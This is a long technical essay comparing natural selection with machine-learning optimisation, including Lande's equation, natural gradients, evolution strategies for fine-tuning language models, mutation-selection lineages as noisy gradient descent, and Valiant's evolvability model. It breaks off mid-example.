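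By Fisher's fundamental theorem, average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, but only if nothing else changes. Mutation and a worsening environment can both lower average fitness while selection raises it. In sexual species, the variance includes only the genetic effects that survive the reshuffling of genes in each generation. The theorem also fails if a type's growth rate depends on how common the other types are. Suppose a population plays rock-paper-scissors, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each type's growth rate is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. The rates are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. Their variance is 0.04, but average fitness stays at zero because every win is another player's loss.

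*The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) gives a version that holds in this case. It replaces the rise in average fitness with the speed at which the shares change, measured using a distance based on Fisher's work in statistics. The square of that speed equals the variance in fitness, even if fitness depends on the mix of types. In the game, the squared speed is 0.04, and the shares keep changing although average fitness does not rise. Harper regards such theorems as mathematical facts that happen to model evolution, not as facts about natural selection.

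### The distance that makes selection steepest ascent

The steepest direction is the one that gives the greatest gain for a given distance, so it depends on how distance is measured. The insects' response is steepest if the squared length of a change Δ is ΔᵀG⁻¹Δ, but not if distance is measured in millimetres. Under the first measure, a change of a given size in millimetres counts as shorter in directions where the population varies more. A step of the same length as the response under this measure, but straight along β, would raise log mean fitness by only 0.16 instead of 0.22.

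The mathematician Siavash Shahshahani used a similar measure for shares. The squared length of a small change is

Σ (Δqᵢ)²/qᵢ

so changing a share of 0.01 by a given amount costs 50 times as much as changing a share of 0.5. To find the steepest step under this measure, maximise the gain Σ fᵢΔqᵢ for a fixed length. At the best step, the extra gain from changing each share a little more must be in proportion to the extra cost, which makes Δqᵢ/qᵢ proportional to fᵢ − c for some constant c. The shares must still add up to 1, so c has to be the average fitness f̄. The result, Δqᵢ ∝ qᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), is the replicator equation.

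Suppose three types have shares of 0.7, 0.29 and 0.01 and growth rates of 1, 2 and 0. With ordinary distance, moving in the steepest direction raises the second share as fast as it lowers the third and leaves the first unchanged, so the third share would soon fall below zero. The replicator equation changes the shares at rates of −0.196, +0.209 and −0.013. Most of the second type's gain then comes from the first type, which is common enough to lose that much.

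Selection is exactly gradient ascent on fitness when fitness is constant. Pathiraja and Wacker prove this for traits with a continuous range of values, and allow fitness to depend on the population under certain conditions. The result cannot hold in rock-paper-scissors, because the shares of the three strategies cycle back to their starting values, and a process that always increases a fixed function cannot return to its starting point.

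Harper's *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) shows that Shahshahani's measure is the Fisher information metric, which measures how distinguishable two probability distributions are. The same metric defines the natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari introduced into machine learning. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) connects the natural gradient to Lande's equation. The natural gradient gives the same movement whatever quantities describe the distribution, so a population that follows a bell curve can be described by its average and covariance instead of by the share of each type. The natural gradient of average fitness then becomes the covariance matrix times the ordinary gradient.

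Two processes that both follow a natural gradient can involve different distributions. In a population, the distribution is over organisms with different traits. In the softmax policies of reinforcement learning, it is over actions. When engineers apply Amari's method to a neural network's weights, the distribution is usually over the network's possible outputs, and there is only one set of weights.

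Otwinowski and LaMont also found a link with Newton's method, an optimization procedure that sets each step by dividing the slope by the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Suppose a trait has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and fitness peaks at a trait value of 3 with a curvature of 1. After selection has acted for a time t, the average has moved by 3/(1/t + 1). This is 1.5 at t = 1 and 2.4 at t = 4, and it approaches 3, the distance Newton's method would cover in one step. But selection alone creates no new trait values, so the average can never pass the highest value already present, which is typically about 2.5 among 100 individuals. Otwinowski and LaMont find that the match with Newton's method breaks down under strong selection, when few variants remain.

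### The force-metric-bias law

Frank's law, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ, generalizes these results. Here θ can represent traits as well as parameters, and f denotes a force, not fitness.

The term Mf is the covariance in the Price equation, rewritten using a linear regression of relative fitness on the parameters. M is the parameters' covariance matrix, and f is the vector of regression slopes. This is Lande's equation with measured slopes instead of derivatives.

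The bias b comes from the transmission term, E(wΔθ), which Frank splits into the average change during transmission and the covariance between that change and fitness. In the earlier example with three types, the descendants of the fittest type fell short by 0.2 and the transmission term was −0.1. The average change was −0.067, and the covariance was −0.033 because the type that fell short also left the most descendants.

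Frank adds the noise ξ to cover random influences. It does not come from the Price equation, which already accounts for the whole change. In SGD, ξ is the learning rate times the error in the mini-batch's estimate of the gradient.

The following example compares four algorithms that adjust two weights. Performance (the negative of the loss) has slopes of 4 and 0.2 and curvatures of 8 and 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Momentum and Adam, a very common training method, also use a running average of past slopes, here 2 and 0.3, which counts for 90% of each update. Adam also divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared slopes, here 16 and 0.04.

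| Algorithm | Metric M | Force part, Mf | Bias, b | Whole step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.02 | 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.02 |
| Newton's method | 0.125, 10 | 0.5, 2 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 2 |
| Momentum | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.002 | 0.18, 0.027 | 0.22, 0.029 |
| Adam | 0.0025, 0.05 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.045, 0.135 | 0.055, 0.145 |

Newton's method moves the second weight 100 times as far as gradient descent does, because performance hardly curves in that direction. Adam also favours the second weight, but its metric depends on the size and noisiness of past slopes, not on curvature. Most of the movement under momentum and Adam comes from the bias. If a mini-batch gave gradient descent a slope of 4.6 for the first weight instead of 4, the extra 0.06 in the step would be noise.

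### From a population to a point

Natural selection and SGD both fit the law, but getting from one to the other requires the limit mentioned at the start, in which the population narrows to a point and some other matrix replaces its covariance matrix as M. Frank justifies this by arguing that M, f and the bias and noise terms are enough to determine how far the average moves, so describing the whole population would add nothing. He writes that "a covariance matrix is just a metric matrix".

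This is right about a single step, but predicting a second step requires each type's share of the population, not only the mean and variance. Suppose relative fitness is initially 1 + 0.25θ and each type's number of offspring stays the same in later generations. In population A, half the members have θ = −1 and half have θ = 1. In population B, 80% have θ = −0.5 and 20% have θ = 2. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so both means move to 0.25 after one generation. But the variance is then 0.94 in A and 1.31 in B, so after another generation the mean is 0.47 in A and 0.56 in B. SGD avoids this problem because the programmer also supplies M for the next step.

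Replacing M also removes a constraint. In the insects, G depends on which genes exist, and it makes the wings grow. An engineer adjusting two weights with the same slopes would normally choose a metric with no covariances, and the second weight would fall. A population with no variation cannot respond to selection, whereas a single weight vector moves whenever the gradient is not zero. Biologists' arguments that a trait failed to evolve for lack of variation therefore have no direct counterpart in SGD. Frank notes that natural processes set the metric in biology, while people choose it in learning algorithms.

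Frank also has to invent a population to use Fisher's metric with a single parameter vector. The metric requires probabilities for alternative parameter values, so he imagines alternatives and assigns them probabilities that rise exponentially with performance. One can invent a population for any algorithm. For example, a step of plain gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.1 matches the response of an imaginary population with a variance of 0.1 in every direction. But nobody tests the members of that population, and none of them leaves more copies than another.

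Vanchurin tries to give the metric a biological meaning by identifying it with the inverse of the population's covariance matrix. This assumes that the population is spread as evenly as possible for a given average and a given typical distance from that average. He then supposes that the metric is a power of the covariance of the noise in the fitness gradient. An exponent of 0 gives SGD, 1 gives the natural gradient and ½ gives something close to Adam. It would then be an empirical question which of these evolution most resembles, but Vanchurin notes that nobody has directly measured the noise covariance.

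In *Direct From Darwin*, the philosopher Daniel Grimmer objects that Frank's law is "taxonomic rather than generative". The law sorts an algorithm into parts, but it does not identify a fitness function or a mode of reproduction that would produce the algorithm, and it cannot distinguish algorithms that could be simulations of evolution from those that could not. Grimmer most strongly criticizes the treatment of noise, which Frank adds without deriving it from genetic drift.

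Grimmer's alternative starts from a lineage of asexual organisms with continuous genotypes. A lineage founded by one individual has no variance, so selection cannot change its average genotype in the first generation. If mutation adds a variance of 0.01 per generation and the slope of log fitness stays at 3, the average moves by 0, then 0.03, then 0.06. The lineage's variance is the learning rate, which grows as mutations accumulate. To control it, the modeller follows only a randomly chosen part of the lineage, which adds drift. The variance of the drift must equal the variance added by mutation minus the change in the lineage's variance. If mutation still adds 0.01 and the learning rate falls from 0.05 to 0.03, the drift needs a variance of 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03.

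SGD fits this scheme if the noise obeys the rule, as do approximate forms of Newton's method and the natural gradient. A mini-batch corresponds to the environment one generation happens to encounter. Adam does not fit, because its momentum keeps moving the weights even when the current slope is zero. In the table, the first weight would still move by 0.045. Natural selection cannot do this, so Grimmer replaces the momentum with extra variance in the direction of past movement, which has an effect only if the slope is not zero.

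This supplies the mechanism that Frank's law lacks, but for a simulated lineage, not an ordinary training run. Plain SGD with a constant learning rate and no added noise satisfies the rule only if the mutation rate is zero, in which case the lineage must contain from the start every genotype it will ever reach.

### Evolution strategies

Some algorithms do use a population to find the gradient. An evolution strategy starts with one parent weight vector θ, makes N copies and adds random noise to each. Copy n has weights θ + σεₙ, where εₙ is a list of random numbers from a bell curve with variance 1 and σ sets the size of the changes. The program scores each copy with a reward Rₙ and then updates the parent:

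θ′ = θ + α × (1/σN) Σ Rₙεₙ

The derivation of Lande's equation explains why this update climbs the average reward. The copies' weights are normally distributed around the parent's with variance σ², so the slope of their average reward is the covariance between reward and weights divided by σ², which equals Cov(R, ε)/σ. Because the noise ε has mean zero, Cov(R, ε) is the average of Rε, which the sum in the formula estimates. If the copies instead reproduced in proportion to their rewards, their average weights would move by σ² times the slope of the log of average reward, as in Lande's equation.

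For example, in the one-weight model from the beginning, the weight is 1.0, the reward is minus the average loss over the three training examples, and σ is 0.1.

| Noise ε | Weight | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | 1.14 | 1.813 |
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 2.114 |
| −0.2 | 0.98 | 2.220 |
| −1.4 | 0.86 | 2.560 |

The average of reward times noise is 0.267, and dividing by 0.1 gives 2.67, which matches the full dataset's gradient in the earlier example. (These four noise values have a variance of exactly 1. Random ones would give a less accurate estimate.)

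The estimate gets much worse as the number of weights grows, because 30 copies explore only 30 random directions. For a model with 500 million weights and a linear reward, the estimated direction would be almost at right angles to the true gradient, with a cosine of about 0.0002. Engineers therefore long assumed that the method could not train large models. Earlier versions used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights.

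Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used 30 copies to fine-tune every weight of language models with up to eight billion weights. In the task, Countdown, a model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They compared the results with those of GRPO and PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, using the same number of scored training questions for each.

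| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Across the seven models the researchers tested, accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points with the evolution strategy, 21.4 with GRPO and 17.9 with PPO. They tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model but used the same settings for the evolution strategy throughout, so the comparison did not favour it. They don't know why 30 copies are enough, but fine-tuning may depend on relatively few of the billions of possible directions.

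In another experiment they rewarded a model only for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, unless a penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. The evolution strategy never did this, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because it maximises the average reward of many perturbed copies of a model instead of the reward of one model. Suppose a single weight earns a reward of 1 in a range 0.01 wide and 0.8 across a broad plateau elsewhere. With σ = 0.1, copies centred on the narrow range average about 0.04, so the plateau scores higher under the evolution strategy. Qiu and colleagues say that direct evidence for this type of explanation is still lacking.

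*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an evolution strategy because its reward depends on how the model's answer to a question relates to its separate answer about whether it knows. This reward is hard to optimize with gradients from individual examples, but an evolution strategy needs only a score for each copy of the model.

Evolution strategies have variation and differences in success, but their inheritance differs from reproduction because no copy has offspring of its own. The program combines all the copies' noise into one new parent, then creates new copies with the same spread, however much selection would have narrowed the old population. Some variants, such as CMA-ES, also reshape the noise to suit the landscape, whereas mutation in Grimmer's model doesn't depend on the landscape.

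To save memory, Qiu and colleagues record only the random seed for each copy in the population. Each process adds the noise from one seed to its model, scores the result, subtracts the noise and moves on to the next seed, so copies that share a process never exist at the same time.

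## Mutation and selection as noisy gradient descent

An evolution strategy builds one new parent from the scores of many mutated copies, whereas the simplest models of mutation and selection follow a single lineage that repeatedly mutates at random and keeps or rejects each change. If the mutations are small enough, the lineage moves along the gradient on average, even though the procedure never calculates a gradient. This limit equivalence concerns only the average movement, so it does not show whether the lineage's random wandering resembles the noise in SGD.

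### Why blind mutations follow the gradient

Suppose a mutation adds a random change to every weight, with all directions equally likely. If the mutation is tiny, the loss changes by the sum of each weight's change times the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, so only the part of the mutation along the gradient affects the loss. Suppose also that the chance of keeping a mutation depends only on the change in loss and is higher when the loss falls.

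Every mutation has a mirror image that makes the same movement along the gradient but the opposite movement perpendicular to it. The two are equally likely to arise and, because they have the same effect on the loss, equally likely to survive, so their perpendicular movements cancel on average. Each downhill mutation also has an uphill counterpart of the same size, but the downhill one is more likely to survive, so the average movement is straight down the gradient.

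For example, suppose the loss has slopes of 3 and 4 with respect to two weights, and consider four equally likely mutations of length 0.01. One changes the weights by −0.006 and −0.008 and lowers the loss by 0.05. Its opposite raises the loss by 0.05. The other two, (0.008, −0.006) and its opposite, leave the loss unchanged. If the lineage keeps the downhill mutation 60% of the time, the uphill one 40% and the sideways ones 50%, the average change is −0.0003 in the first weight and −0.0004 in the second, the same 3 to 4 ratio as the slopes.

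### The Metropolis rule

The rule for keeping mutations determines how far the lineage moves and how noisy its path is. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, worked this out for the Metropolis rule, which physicists use to simulate particles at a given temperature. Each mutation changes every weight by an independent random amount from a normal distribution with variance σ². The lineage always keeps a mutation that lowers the loss U. If a mutation raises the loss by ΔU, the lineage keeps it with probability e^(−βΔU), where β is an inverse temperature. The higher β is, the less often the lineage keeps mutations that raise the loss.

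When mutations are small, the probability of keeping a harmful one is about 1 − βΔU. A lineage that kept everything would have an average movement of zero, so all of the average movement comes from the harmful mutations it rejects. For one weight with slope g, the lineage rejects a harmful change of size ε with probability βgε. The average movement is therefore βg times the contribution of harmful mutations to the average of ε², which is σ²/2. With many weights, the average change per mutation is

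−(βσ²/2) ∇U

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The lineage also keeps nearly every mutation, so each weight receives independent noise with variance σ² per step.

In the one-weight model from the beginning, the slope over the full dataset is −2.67 at a weight of 1.0. If σ is 0.001 and β is 10, the learning rate is 0.000005 and the weight rises by an average of 0.0000133 per mutation. The typical random change is 0.001, about 75 times as large. The random changes partly cancel while the average increases add up, so the two totals become comparable after about 5,600 mutations, at roughly 0.075 each.

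If β is infinite, by contrast, the lineage never accepts a higher loss. The average step is then σ/√(2π), about 0.4σ, in the steepest downhill direction, however steep the slope. Whitelam and colleagues compare this to clipped gradient descent, which limits the length of the gradient. The lineage rejects half of all mutations, so the noise variance falls to σ²/2.

Whitelam and colleagues tested both versions on small networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. They compared a million steps of gradient descent with ten million mutations at infinite β, using a network of 90 parameters. Individual lineages fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 lineages stayed close to it, though the largest weights differed somewhat. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 lineages was almost identical to the network that gradient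 descent produced. With β = 1,000, individual lineages looked little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 still followed it approximately. Larger mutations made the match worse, and very large ones would prevent learning.

The average weight across lineages doesn't always follow gradient descent, though. It moves according to the average slope across the lineages, which matches the slope at the average weight only if the lineages stay close together or the loss is quadratic. Suppose the loss has two equally deep valleys, at weights of −1 and 1, with a ridge at 0. Gradient descent starting from 0.1 goes to 1. Noisy lineages starting from 0.1 would end up in both valleys, and their average weight could be near 0, even though none of them settled there.

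### Mutations that spread one at a time

A similar argument applies to a population if each mutation either spreads to everyone, which geneticists call fixation, or disappears before the next one arises. The lineage is then the sequence of genomes that the whole population shares, and the chance of keeping a mutation is its probability of fixation.

In the Moran process, a standard model in which one individual reproduces and one dies at each step, a single new mutant with a 1% fitness advantage has a 1.57% chance of fixation in a population of 100. A neutral mutant has a 1% chance, and a mutant with the corresponding disadvantage has a 0.59% chance. The advantageous mutant is therefore 2.7 times as likely to fix as the disadvantageous one, but chance eliminates nearly all mutants of all three kinds.

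This description holds only when mutations are very rare. *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions* (Manhart, Haldane and Morozov, 2012) gives a limit on the mutation rate that depends on the population size and the length of DNA. For 100 letters of DNA in a population of 10,000, the rate can be at most about one in nine million per letter per generation.

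The proof that the average step follows the gradient also requires a genome of continuous numbers, a fixed fitness function, and tiny mutations that are equally likely in every direction. No real population meets all of these conditions, and relaxing each one has a different effect.

If fitness depends on the rest of the population, the slope changes as the population evolves. Selection may then maintain a stable mixture, as it does with the two sexes, so a mutation can persist without spreading to the whole population. The closest counterpart in machine learning is self-play, where a program trains against copies of itself. Fitness has no slope in the strict sense when the genome is DNA, because DNA changes by whole letters, so selection can respond only to differences in fitness between neighbouring sequences.

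If mutations are larger in some directions, the average step tilts towards those directions. In the Metropolis model, each weight has a learning rate of βσᵢ²/2, where σᵢ² is the variance of its mutations. Suppose two weights have slopes of 3 and 4 and equal mutation variances. Doubling the typical mutation size in the first weight quadruples its learning rate, so the two weights change in the ratio 12 to 4 instead of 3 to 4. The mutation variances act as the metric, much like the genetic variances in Lande's equation.

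The effect of a larger mutation depends on the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. In the one-weight model, the loss is lowest at a weight of 2.33. At a weight of 2.2, adding 0.3 would lower the loss by 0.08 if the slope stayed constant, but the weight overshoots the minimum and the loss rises by 0.01.

If several beneficial mutations arise at once in an asexual population, their carriers compete and some of the mutations disappear. Sexual reproduction can bring the mutations together in the same genomes, so that each can fix independently of the others. Their sum then points along the gradient on average, provided that no mutation changes the effect of another. That condition holds for infinitesimal mutations but often fails for real ones. The model still leaves out speciation, as well as genes that spread at the expense of the rest of the genome.

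### The dispute over noise and step size

"Noisy gradient descent" describes these models well, but their noise differs from SGD's. Mutations in the models change each weight independently, whereas SGD's noise comes from sampling examples and is correlated across weights because a single example affects many weights at once.

Suppose a network's output is (w₁ + w₂)x. Every example gives the two weights the same slope, so SGD always changes them by the same amount and their difference stays constant. In a mutating lineage, the difference drifts randomly because the loss depends only on the sum. With σ = 0.001, it would typically drift by about 0.14 over 10,000 accepted mutations. SGD stops at any weights that fit every training example perfectly, because all the slopes are zero there, but a lineage that accepts some harmful mutations keeps moving.

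Natural environments also vary, and if each generation met a different sample of conditions, selection would push correlated traits up and down together, as mini-batches do. This would add correlated noise but not remove the independent noise from mutation. In the one-weight model, the slopes of the three possible pairs of examples have a standard deviation of about 1.25. Multiplying this by the learning rate of 0.000005 gives noise of about 0.000006 per step, about 160 times smaller than the mutation noise of 0.001.

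Step size is also disputed. SGD multiplies the gradient by a learning rate that does not depend on the gradient's length. In a mutating lineage, how the step varies with the slope depends on the rule for keeping mutations. Under the Metropolis rule, the learning rate is constant only if selection on each mutation is weak, that is, if β times σ times the gradient's length is well below 1. The table gives average steps as multiples of σ, for a loss that is linear over the range of a mutation.

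| β × σ × gradient length | Step if the learning rate were constant | Actual average step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.40 |

The lineage's average step is proportional to the gradient on gentle slopes and levels off on steep ones at about 0.4σ, the value for infinite β.

Defenders reply that engineers also rescale their steps, as Adam does, and that most training runs change the learning rate over time, so the lineage belongs to the same broad family of methods. But belonging to that family shows little, because the gradient is the only special direction of the loss within a tiny neighbourhood, and any unbiased method that compares nearby losses will follow it on average. Differences within the family also matter in practice. Adam often trains networks faster than SGD and can reach different solutions, and SGD works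 with steps far too large for the small-step limit to apply.

The equivalence can therefore support arguments that depend only on the average direction of movement, but not arguments about which of several equally good solutions training will reach, because that often depends on the noise.

### Choosing the best of many mutants

A lineage can have the same noise as SGD if the mini-batch determines which mutant wins and there are so many mutants that the randomness of mutation disappears. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, prove a limit equivalence of this kind. They start from the Gillespie–Orr model in population genetics, which describes a well-adapted population just after its environment changes. The model assumes that each individual has one copy of its genome, that selection is strong compared with chance, and that mutations are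 rare enough to spread one at a time.

Their algorithm tries N random changes to the weights, scores each on a mini-batch and keeps the best. As N grows without limit and the permitted size of the change shrinks to zero, the chosen change converges to the step SGD would take on the same mini-batch. In the one-weight model, SGD's step on the first two examples moved the weight from 1.0 to 1.4. Searching all changes of up to 0.4 also gives 1.4, because the loss on that mini-batch keeps falling as the weight rises from 1.0 to 1.4.

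However, the proof requires the largest permitted change to equal the length of the SGD step, which depends on the slope. A population with a fixed mutation size would move in the right direction but take steps of the same length on steep and gentle slopes.

The number of mutants needed is the larger problem. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random direction falls within a given angle of the gradient. For 30 degrees, the chance is one in 6 with two weights, one in 15 with three, about one in 3,500 with ten, and about one in 10³¹ with a hundred.

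In practice, Kucharavy and colleagues needed far fewer mutants. They trained a network with 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, trying only 20 mutants per step, and it exceeded 60% accuracy after 800 steps. Guessing would give about 10%, though networks of this type routinely exceed 95% with SGD. They suggest that a mutant need not match the full gradient, because SGD steps calculated from different batches of four images typically differed by about 80 degrees. But this does not show that the successful mutants resembled SGD steps. The best of 20 random directions in so many dimensions is typically about 89 degrees from the gradient, and a small gain at each step is enough to make some progress.

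Kucharavy and colleagues also argue against combining successful mutants, because they found that improving mutations were almost at right angles to one another. But any two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. Evolution strategies rely on averaging mutations, which cancels much of their sideways movement and keeps the small downhill part they share. If 100 mutations each have a cosine of 0.01 with the downhill direction (1 would be a perfect match), their average has a cosine of about 0.1.

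Biologists associate a flat fitness peak, where small changes do little harm, with tolerance of mutation. Many researchers had associated flat minima of a network's loss with good performance on new data, but Kucharavy and colleagues predicted, by analogy with genetics, that flatness would instead reflect redundancy in the features a network uses. They trained networks on eight of the ten digits and then introduced the other two. Networks at flatter minima handled corrupted images better but did not learn the new digits any faster. This supports the prediction for one small task, but the prediction did not depend on the theorem.

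### Following one lineage in an asexual population

In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer objects to both approaches. He regards temperature as a concept borrowed from physics, and points out that a falling learning rate would require the temperature or the mutation size to change on a schedule. He also notes that Kucharavy and colleagues' method treats every direction alike, so it cannot reproduce optimizers that rescale the gradient. His own proof, in which a lineage's variance serves as the learning rate, depends on how a modeller divides up an asexual population.

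If an individual's fitness does not depend on the rest of the population and nobody interbreeds, groups within the population evolve independently. The modeller can therefore split the population into groups in any way, follow each one separately, and recover the whole exactly by weighting each group by its accumulated fitness. Grimmer uses groups whose traits follow narrow bell curves. If log fitness is close to quadratic across a group's range, the group's next generation also follows a bell curve, so Lande's equation still applies.

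On this account, genetic drift is the noise that comes from following one randomly chosen part of a population, rather than the whole, as mutation increases its variance. Suppose people's heights have a variance of 50 cm² and the modeller sorts the people into groups that each have a variance of 30 cm². The group averages must then have a variance of 20 cm², so choosing a group at random shifts the average height by a random amount with that variance.

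By the same reasoning, the learning rate can rise no faster than mutation adds variance, because variance has no other source. If mutation adds 0.01 per generation, the learning rate needs at least two generations to rise from 0.03 to 0.05. Engineers, who often raise the learning rate at the start of training, can do so as fast as they like.

At the opposite extreme, a modeller could follow a single individual in each generation. The lineage would then move purely at random, and all of the selection would appear in the weights used to recombine the lineages. This describes the whole population as accurately as the version in which lineages climb the slope. As with the groupings in the Price equation, the analyst's choice determines how much of the change counts as selection within a lineage.

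With a constant learning rate, Grimmer's rule requires independent noise in every weight at every step, with the same variance as the mutations. Ordinary SGD has only the noise from mini-batches, which does not meet this requirement.

Grimmer replaces Adam's momentum with extra variance, and also has to change how Adam rescales each step. Adam's rescaling uses the current gradient, but a modeller has to choose the shape of a group before a random choice determines its position. Grimmer therefore uses only gradients up to the previous step. His version of momentum speeds up the lineage as Adam would when the current gradient points the same way as past gradients, and has no effect when it is at right angles to them.

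He tested the result on the Rosenbrock function, a standard two-weight problem with a narrow, curved ridge. Plain gradient ascent with evolutionary noise failed and mostly wandered, because the sharp curvature across the ridge limited its learning rate to about 0.000003 while mutation added a variance of 0.0001. Adam with simple noise and the modified version both climbed the ridge. This is evidence that the modification preserves Adam's main advantage on one small problem, but not that it would train a large network as well.

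### Where the noise leads

With constant noise, a lineage never stops moving. In many cases the probability of finding it at each point eventually stops changing, and these probabilities form the stationary distribution. For the Metropolis rule, the stationary probability of a set of weights is proportional to e^(−βU), which physicists call the Boltzmann distribution. In the one-weight model with β = 10, the weight ends up spread around 2.33 with a standard deviation of 0.22. With smaller mutations, the lineage takes longer to reach the same distribution.

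In *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, Sella and Hirsh (2005) derived a similar long-run distribution for the fixed genotypes in a finite population and drew an exact analogy with thermodynamics. Manhart and colleagues later extended the result from the Moran process to every model of this type that looks the same forwards and backwards in time. If mutation alone would make all genotypes equally common, the time a population spends at each one is proportional to its fitness raised to a power that depends on the population size N. In the Moran process, the power is N − 1.

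In the long run, a population of 100 spends 1.01⁹⁹, or about 2.7, times as long at a genotype that is 1% fitter than another. A population of 1,000 spends about 20,750 times as long there. Small populations can therefore spend much of their time at poor genotypes. If there were ten poor genotypes for each one that is 1% fitter, a population of 100 would spend about 79% of its time at a poor one. Sella and Hirsh use "free fitness" for the quantity that balances selection against the greater number of poor genotypes.

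They also found that beneficial and harmful mutations fix equally often in the long run, contrary to a basic tenet of the nearly neutral theory of molecular evolution. In the example with two genotypes, a population at the less fit one is 2.7 times as likely to switch as a population at the fitter one. But the population spends 2.7 times as long at the fitter one, so switches in the two directions are equally common.

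This partly answers Grimmer's complaint about temperature. If the loss is minus the logarithm of fitness and β is N − 1, the Moran process and the Metropolis rule have the same ratio between the chance of making a change and the chance of reversing it. A large population therefore behaves like a cold physical system, which rarely moves to a higher energy. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* argues that the link between population size and temperature is less well justified than the link between loss and fitness. It compares the model to an ideal gas because the model ignores interactions between mutations. Manhart and colleagues allow such interactions within the short stretch of DNA they consider, but not between that stretch and the rest of the genome.

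SGD with a constant learning rate also has a stationary distribution. According to *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016), its shape depends on the learning rate, the mini-batch size and any matrix that rescales the gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, 2017) describes how to set these to bring the distribution as close as possible to a Bayesian posterior.

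In the one-weight model, if SGD uses one random example per step, the weight settles around 2.33, with a standard deviation of 0.16 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.05 at a learning rate of 0.01. If we assume that the answers contain random errors with a variance of 1 and use a flat prior on the weight, the posterior has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.41. SGD matches that spread at a learning rate of about 0.35, but not the exact shape of the posterior. A Metropolis lineage with β = 3 matches the posterior exactly.

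The two stationary distributions are easy to match for one weight, but often impossible to match for many. Raising SGD's learning rate widens its distribution, whereas the spread of a Metropolis lineage depends only on β. SGD's spread also varies by direction, depending on how much the training examples' gradients differ. In the network with two weights that share an input, the difference w₁ − w₂ has no spread under SGD, but wanders without limit under the Metropolis rule, whatever the value of β.

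### The cost of guessing a direction

These models show that selection can follow the gradient without calculating it, but the search becomes extremely slow when there are many weights. If a random mutation in N dimensions is scaled to length 1, its squared components add up to 1, so each averages 1/N. Its component along the gradient, which is the cosine of the angle between the two, is therefore typically about 1/√N. This is about 0.1 for the 90 parameters in Whitelam and colleagues' first network. For a billion weights it is about 0.00003, so a tiny random mutation typically changes the loss by only about 0.003% as much as a gradient step of the same length.

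Rejecting every harmful mutation helps only a little. The average step along the gradient is then 0.4σ per mutation, while the random sideways movement adds up over all N weights. A lineage therefore needs about πN mutations before its progress down the gradient equals its sideways movement. For a billion weights, that is roughly three billion mutations, each requiring an evaluation of the loss. Backpropagation calculates every slope at once with about as much computation as a few evaluations. Evolution strategies reduce the gap by averaging over mutated copies, but 30 copies improve the cosine between the step and the gradient only about fivefold.

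Selection acts on a mutation's total effect, so it keeps the harmful parts of a beneficial mutation along with the helpful ones, much as a harmful gene can spread because it sits beside a beneficial one. If a billion weights have slopes of equal size, a surviving mutation moves only about 50.001% of them in the helpful direction, while a small gradient step moves all of them that way.

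## Evolution described as a learning algorithm

Selection keeps or rejects each mutation in a lineage only according to its total effect. The same restriction appears in learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies which rules a program can work out from examples and how much data and time it needs. Several researchers have therefore described evolution as a learner and asked what it can achieve. They disagree about whether the learner is a lineage, a gene or a network of genes.

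### Valiant's evolvability

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, asked which mechanisms selection can produce in a realistic number of generations. The model treats an organism as a circuit that responds to its conditions. There are n conditions, x₁ to xₙ, each either +1 or −1, such as whether or not a cell is making a particular protein. For every combination of conditions there is a best response, also +1 or −1, and the target function f lists these best responses. The organism has its own function r, encoded in a representation such as a genome. Its performance is

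Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

where D(x) is the probability that the organism meets the combination x. Performance is 1 if the organism always responds correctly, 0 if it is right half the time and −1 if it is always wrong.

In each generation, mutation produces a limited set of variants of r. Each variant receives an average score over a sample of experiences. If any variants beat r by at least a fixed tolerance, one of them replaces r. Otherwise the next r is one of those that scored about the same as r, which may be r itself. The experiences affect the outcome only through the average scores.

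Valiant calls a class of target functions evolvable if, for every target in the class, a lineage with any starting point r almost certainly comes within a small error ε of perfect performance. The numbers of variants, experiences and generations may grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε and the number of conditions n. As n rises from 10 to 100, the polynomial n² grows from 100 to 10,000, while the exponential 2ⁿ grows from about 1,000 to about 10³⁰.

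Monotone conjunctions are one evolvable class. Each gives +1 only when every condition on its list is +1. Suppose the target is "x₁ and x₄", all combinations of condition values are equally likely, and the organism starts with the rule "x₂". Mutations can add, drop or swap a condition.

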